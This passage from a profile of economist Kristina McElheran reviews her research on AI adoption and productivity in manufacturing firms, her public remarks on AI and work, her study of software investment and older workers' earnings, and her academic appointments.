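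McElheran and colleagues estimated that plants without AI had 40% higher labour productivity if their firm used it elsewhere, perhaps because one factory could pass on what its AI system had learned to another at little cost. However, the instrument for this estimate was the number of other plants in the firm that reported no lack of expertise. Since nearly nine in ten plants reported no lack, that number mostly reflects how many plants the firm owns. The listed controls include plant size but not firm size, so part of the 40% may just be the advantage of belonging to a big company.

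### Growth from 2017 to 2021

The evidence for the upward part of the curve comes from firms that already used AI in 2017. Over the next four years, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with 0.8% more growth in employment, 0.5% more in revenue and 0.3% more in labour productivity. Total manufacturing employment fell by 1.5% over the same period.

McElheran and colleagues reported a labour productivity gain of roughly 2% for younger firms, but in their equation that figure applies to a firm about one year old. The equation gives about 0.3% for a firm aged 25 and zero for one in its mid-forties. In the earlier period, from 2012 to 2017, the estimated effect of AI on value added was positive for firms younger than about 13 and negative for older ones. Losses were also smaller for firms that aimed to grow by entering new markets, but not for firms that aimed to cut costs.

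These results include only firms that survived until 2021. If AI did the most damage to firms that then closed, the results overstate its benefits. McElheran and colleagues described the gains as conditional on survival and warned that the long-term effects could be "less rosy" than their estimates. They also had no instrument for this part of the study, so they could not rule out that firms already likely to grow were quicker to adopt AI.

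Even taken at face value, the growth figures don't show that the average AI user recovered its early losses, let alone rose above its starting point, as a full J-curve would require. Value added had fallen by about 2% by 2017, and labour productivity then grew by an extra 0.3%, though these are different measures. McElheran and colleagues said their data could not show when the net returns became positive.

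### Public companies and British firms

Babina, He and Jiang (2026) are more optimistic in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*. They studied American public companies and measured each company's investment in AI by how many AI-skilled workers it employed. In their main estimates, as reported by Long (2026) in *Fact of the Week*, companies with one standard deviation more growth in their share of AI workers had 7.5 percentage points more TFP growth from 2018 to 2024, or a little over one point a year.

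The two studies can be reconciled. Public companies that hire AI specialists are probably the kind of committed adopters that McElheran's instrument leaves out. Babina, He and Jiang also followed firms for longer, and Babina notes in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, a summary of the work, that the gains built up gradually over several years. They were largest in companies that started with little organization capital, the durable knowledge built into a firm's systems and processes. This fits the American factory results, in which the plants with the most accumulated know-how lost the most.

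In *More than just plug and play*, Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used British data to examine whether good management comes before AI. They scored firms on their management practices in 2020 and checked which ones used AI in 2023. Their main sample was 1,292 firms that considered AI relevant to their business. A firm with a management score one standard deviation higher was about four percentage points more likely to use AI. In slides from September 2026, Coyle and colleagues reported nearly the same result.

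The practices that best predicted AI use in Britain, performance indicators and targets, are also the ones that older American plants seem to have lost. A plant may need good monitoring to adopt AI and then let that monitoring lapse. But Coyle and colleagues found stronger links with AI use when they used management scores from 2023, and suggested that AI might have improved some practices. That would be the opposite of what McElheran and colleagues inferred about older plants. Settling the question would require measuring the same plants' practices before and after they adopted AI.

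Management scores did not predict the use of robots, specialized software or specialized equipment, so Coyle and colleagues argued that AI makes unusual demands on an organization. They acknowledged a simpler explanation, that AI was new and the other technologies were mature. Among firms with several sites, those that made product decisions only at headquarters were 5.6 percentage points less likely to use AI. McElheran's early work examined a similar choice, whether firms let local managers buy a plant's computers or leave that decision to headquarters.

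### Do the results apply to generative AI?

The factory data end before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. These plants used AI mostly for prediction, and it had to fit around machines, stock and shift patterns. McElheran and colleagues accepted that early losses might shrink as the technology matures and firms learn to use it.

Some newer tools need much less reorganization. Barwick, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Shared Business Infrastructure*, studied a Chinese e-commerce platform that developed generative AI centrally and built it into the software its sellers already used. Adopting it raised small sellers' monthly sales by 51.6%, and the smallest sellers had the largest percentage gains.

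In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Programmers wrote code more productively, but the firms' software output rose by less. With AI agents, the bottleneck was code review, which took longer and led to more revisions. A factory has a similar problem when AI speeds up one step and the next can't keep up, although Chen and Stratton still found a gain, while McElheran and colleagues found a loss.

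Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 executives for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* and found gains in labour productivity, with the largest in finance and high-skill services. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, though most had seen no effect so far. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI's effect on American productivity growth was still small and that most firms used it lightly or not at all.

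## Public views on AI and work, and her present post (2023 to 2026)

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT came out, Scott Wallsten asked McElheran whether it would fundamentally change the workplace. Wallsten, president of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, was interviewing her for its podcast. McElheran expected the change to take longer than technologists predicted and to come "in fits and starts", with winners and losers who might be impossible to identify in advance. The transcript, *Kristina McElheran on The Effects of AI on Workers and Firms* (2023), is the fullest account of her views in her own words. She has since made similar arguments in two MIT Sloan articles and a keynote at the European Central Bank.

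### How fast firms change

McElheran told Wallsten that technology moves exponentially while organizations move linearly. She cited research by Duke University economist Dan Gross on AT&T, which took about 80 years to automate its telephone switching. She also recalled that the economist James Bessen had found only one occupation, elevator operator, that technology had made completely obsolete. Her own surveys measure how many firms used AI at a given date, not how quickly an organization can change.

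She returned to the subject when Eastwood interviewed her about the 2017 Census figures for *The who, what, and where of AI adoption in America*. She said the data show that AI is harder to use than people imply when they talk as if it is "everywhere all at once". She argued that the 2017 rate of 6% was still informative, citing a November 2023 Census survey in which fewer than 4% of firms used AI. The two surveys used different questions, so the comparison is weak evidence that little had changed.

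By the winter of 2025–26, 18% of American firms reported using AI, though the survey question was broader by then. Firms have probably adopted AI faster than her remarks suggested. Her doubts about quick results have held up better, since most executives in that winter's four-country survey had seen no effect on productivity or employment.

McElheran told Wallsten that the next survey would find much more AI use, but also more "positivity bias", as firms became keener to say they used it. Companies had sometimes called the same kind of forecasting AI and sometimes logistic regression, an old statistical method. She joked that the choice could depend on whether they were trying to raise money. If she is right, some of the recent growth in reported AI use comes from firms relabelling methods they already used.

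### Reorganizing work around AI

McElheran explained complements to Wallsten with an example from baking. She had baked good loaves with industrial yeast and with sourdough, but when she mixed the two recipes the results were "universally terrible". In her account, a factory that wants efficiency does well with steady demand, specialized workers, and equipment and routines that reduce variation, while a young firm still learning about its market needs rented cloud computing and looser management.

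The factory recipe comes from her study of predictive analytics. The recipe for young firms had less published evidence behind it because it drew on then-unpublished work on cloud computing.

In the interview with Eastwood, she described AI as closer to a "point solution", a tool for one task, than to enterprise software, which requires a company to change many processes together. She added that if one part of a system improves and the rest can't keep pace, "things start to come unglued". By 2025 she was putting more weight on the need for the whole system to adapt. "AI isn't plug-and-play," she said in MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*, because it "requires systemic change". The factory study, which found early losses, had appeared between the two interviews.

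She presented that study in Frankfurt on 1 April 2025, in the first keynote of a European Central Bank conference. In the title of her talk, listed in the programme, *The transformative power of AI* (European Central Bank, 2025), she called AI "a new general-purpose technology". She and her co-authors had declined to call it that in their paper on AI use in 2017.

At the conference, she said that "in the short term, we see a lot of pain", according to Interaksyon's news report *Early AI adopters saw drop in output before bouncing back*. She blamed AI's interference with established practices, such as keeping inventories low. She said firms that came through did better afterwards, but "surviving this seems like part of the problem". That caveat is fair, because her data cover only firms that survived.

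Some of her other remarks go further than the paper. She told MIT Sloan that old firms used structured management practices less after they adopted AI, a decline she and her colleagues had only inferred. She also said that large firms reach the upswing faster because they can spread the benefits over more output and more customers. The paper's closest evidence for this is its shaky estimate of benefits passing between plants of the same firm.

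McElheran said in Frankfurt that older companies generally did not rebound and that they tend to be larger, Interaksyon reported. Age could hurt a company while size helps it, but the manager of a big, old manufacturer can't tell from her remarks which effect is stronger.

She was still presenting the study in September 2025, in a webinar for the Luohan Academy, a research institute in Hangzhou. In the webinar abstract, McElheran and colleagues claimed "causal evidence" of a J-curve, a phrase they had already dropped from the paper's abstract.

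### Software and older workers

Much of McElheran's concern about who loses from new technology comes from a study of ordinary business software. *Twisting the demand curve* (2023) estimated how a firm's investment in software affects its workers' earnings at different ages. McElheran wrote it with Erling Barth of Norway's Institute for Social Research, Richard Freeman of Harvard and James Davis, then at a Census Bureau research data centre in Boston.

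They linked Census records of firms' software investment to individual workers' earnings over more than a decade. They counted only software that firms had treated as a capital investment, not as a day-to-day expense. A company that rents most of its programs by subscription may therefore appear to use little software.

Firms that invest in software may simply hire better-paid people to begin with. To deal with this, the four economists extended the AKM model, named after John Abowd, Francis Kramarz and David Margolis. The model separates the part of a person's pay that follows them from job to job from the part that depends on the employer. In simplified form, the extended version is:

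log(earnings) = β(age)·software + job-spell effect + firm-and-year effect + ε

A job spell is one worker's time with one employer. The job-spell effect removes anything fixed about that pairing, such as an unusually good match between the person and the firm. Good matches might be more common among older workers, who have had longer to find them. The firm-and-year effect accounts for a firm raising pay and buying software in the same good year. β(age) is the remaining link between software and earnings for each age group.

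Software raised earnings, but the gain shrank after age 50 and eventually fell to about zero, according to the 2020 working paper version of *Twisting the Demand Curve*. Older workers missed a rise that their younger colleagues received, but software did not lower their pay. McElheran told Wallsten that older workers were also more likely to leave their firms. The data could not show where they all went, though she thought anecdotal evidence pointed to early retirement or to lower-paid or less satisfying jobs.

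Barth and colleagues also tested whether older workers gain less because they have less bargaining power, whatever the firm invests in. If so, weak bargaining power should also have reduced older workers' share of the gains from equipment other than IT. But the effects of equipment on pay differed from those of software, so they concluded that the technology itself was responsible.

Younger workers also seemed to lose out at first, but McElheran said on the podcast that this result disappeared once she and her co-authors accounted for the different jobs and firms that young people go into. She thinks mid-career workers gain most because they know how their own firm operates, including things nobody has written down, though the study measured only earnings, not knowledge. She also suggested that older workers have less incentive to learn new software, which would explain the drop after 50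 equally well.

In January 2021 she summed up the findings of *Twisting the Demand Curve* for Keystone (2021): "When a firm invests heavily in software, workers in those firms earn more." But high-wage workers gained more than low-wage workers, and earnings rose more in high-wage firms than in low-wage ones. Barth and colleagues warned that software may therefore widen inequality within and between firms. This supports her argument to Wallsten that anyone worried about wage inequality should look closely at inequality between firms.

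AI may not affect older workers in the same way, and McElheran has offered her own experience as a reason. She was once very good at programming in Stata, a statistics package, but never learned its newer rival, R. Now an AI tool could turn what she knew into working code. If her case is typical, AI makes experience more valuable, and sending older workers back to a coding class may be a mistake. But AI is especially likely to help an economist who already knows which analysis she wants, and McElheran offered no data on anyone else.

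She has also argued that the gains and losses from AI fall on different places. She told Eastwood that firms were using AI in production well beyond the areas that invent and sell it, and the article mentions manufacturing hubs in the Midwest and cities in the South. Her evidence for this is thin because the 2017 city rankings are so unstable.

### Advice on policy

McElheran said on the podcast that she has an "instinctive allergy to making bold policy recommendations". She teaches management and spends less time on public policy. But she objected when Wallsten suggested that some older workers might retire early on a share of the productivity gains. She was "deeply uncomfortable" with making many people "comfortable but irrelevant", because society would lose their abilities and they would lose their influence over it. Her objection is a judgement about what people are owed, which her research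 can't settle.

She said people need inspiration, cash and time to retrain, and that not everyone has them. She wanted workers to have more say in what they learn, since they often know best what they care about and could do well.

She felt confident about only one policy, which was experimentation. Governments could try different ways to retrain and compensate workers, collect data on the results and build policy on what worked. She told Wallsten that she gives her children the same advice: "When in doubt go find out." She did not want to delay action for endless studies, and she worried that there was not much time. Acting quickly is hard to reconcile with building policy on results, because it can take years to learn whether a training programme has improved someone's career.

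She also complained that attention was going to whoever could tell the "biggest, scariest story" about AI, and that science fiction had shaped too much of the conversation. She did not take a position in any of these interviews on catastrophic risk from AI or on how governments should regulate it.

Several economists close to her have since called for urgent preparation. In a joint statement released on 13 July 2026, Brynjolfsson, her Rotman colleague Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Tom Cunningham of the research organization METR warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, *We Must Act Now* (2026), Korinek said that steam, electricity and computers had each given societies decades to adapt, but that AI might give them only a few years. In 2023 McElheran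 had cited steam and electricity to argue that AI, too, would take longer than people expected.

It is unclear whether she signed. Ethier (2026), in *Dozens Of B-School Profs Warn*, named more than 30 of the 40 business-school professors among the first signatories, but not her. Two days later the list was approaching 2,000 names, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026). A signature would indicate little about how fast she expects change to come. Hemmadi (2026), in *Prominent economists and tech leaders say AI's impact must be studied*, pointed out that the signatories included Daron Acemoglu, who predicts only a small productivity gain, and Chad Jones, who says AI could greatly speed up economic growth.

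McElheran's Stanford profile records that she advised the Government of Canada on AI commercialization, and that a 2022 White House report on AI and the workforce cited her research. She has also presented her work at the Bank of Canada, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the International Monetary Fund. She may have had more influence through the Census data she helped to collect, which more than 130 active research projects use. Statistical agencies in several countries have begun similar work.

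### Her present post

The University of Toronto gave McElheran tenure in 2025, after eleven years as an assistant professor. She is now an associate professor of strategic management at its Scarborough campus and at the Rotman School of Management, the university's business school.

In Toronto, she is also a Lab Economist at the Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for early-stage science companies, and a full member of the Acceleration Consortium, whose researchers use AI and automation to speed up scientific discovery. The Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society made her an affiliate in 2020 and a faculty fellow for 2024 to 2026.

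She has been a fellow of Boston University's Technology and Policy Research Initiative since 2018 and of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, since 2020. It is less clear whether she is still a fellow at MIT. Her University of Toronto page lists her MIT appointment as ending in 2024, but the biography on the same page still calls her a fellow of the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, as does her Stanford profile. A 2025 MIT Sloan article called her a digital fellow. An OECD speaker biography for a 2026 event lists her Stanford and Toronto affiliations but not MIT.
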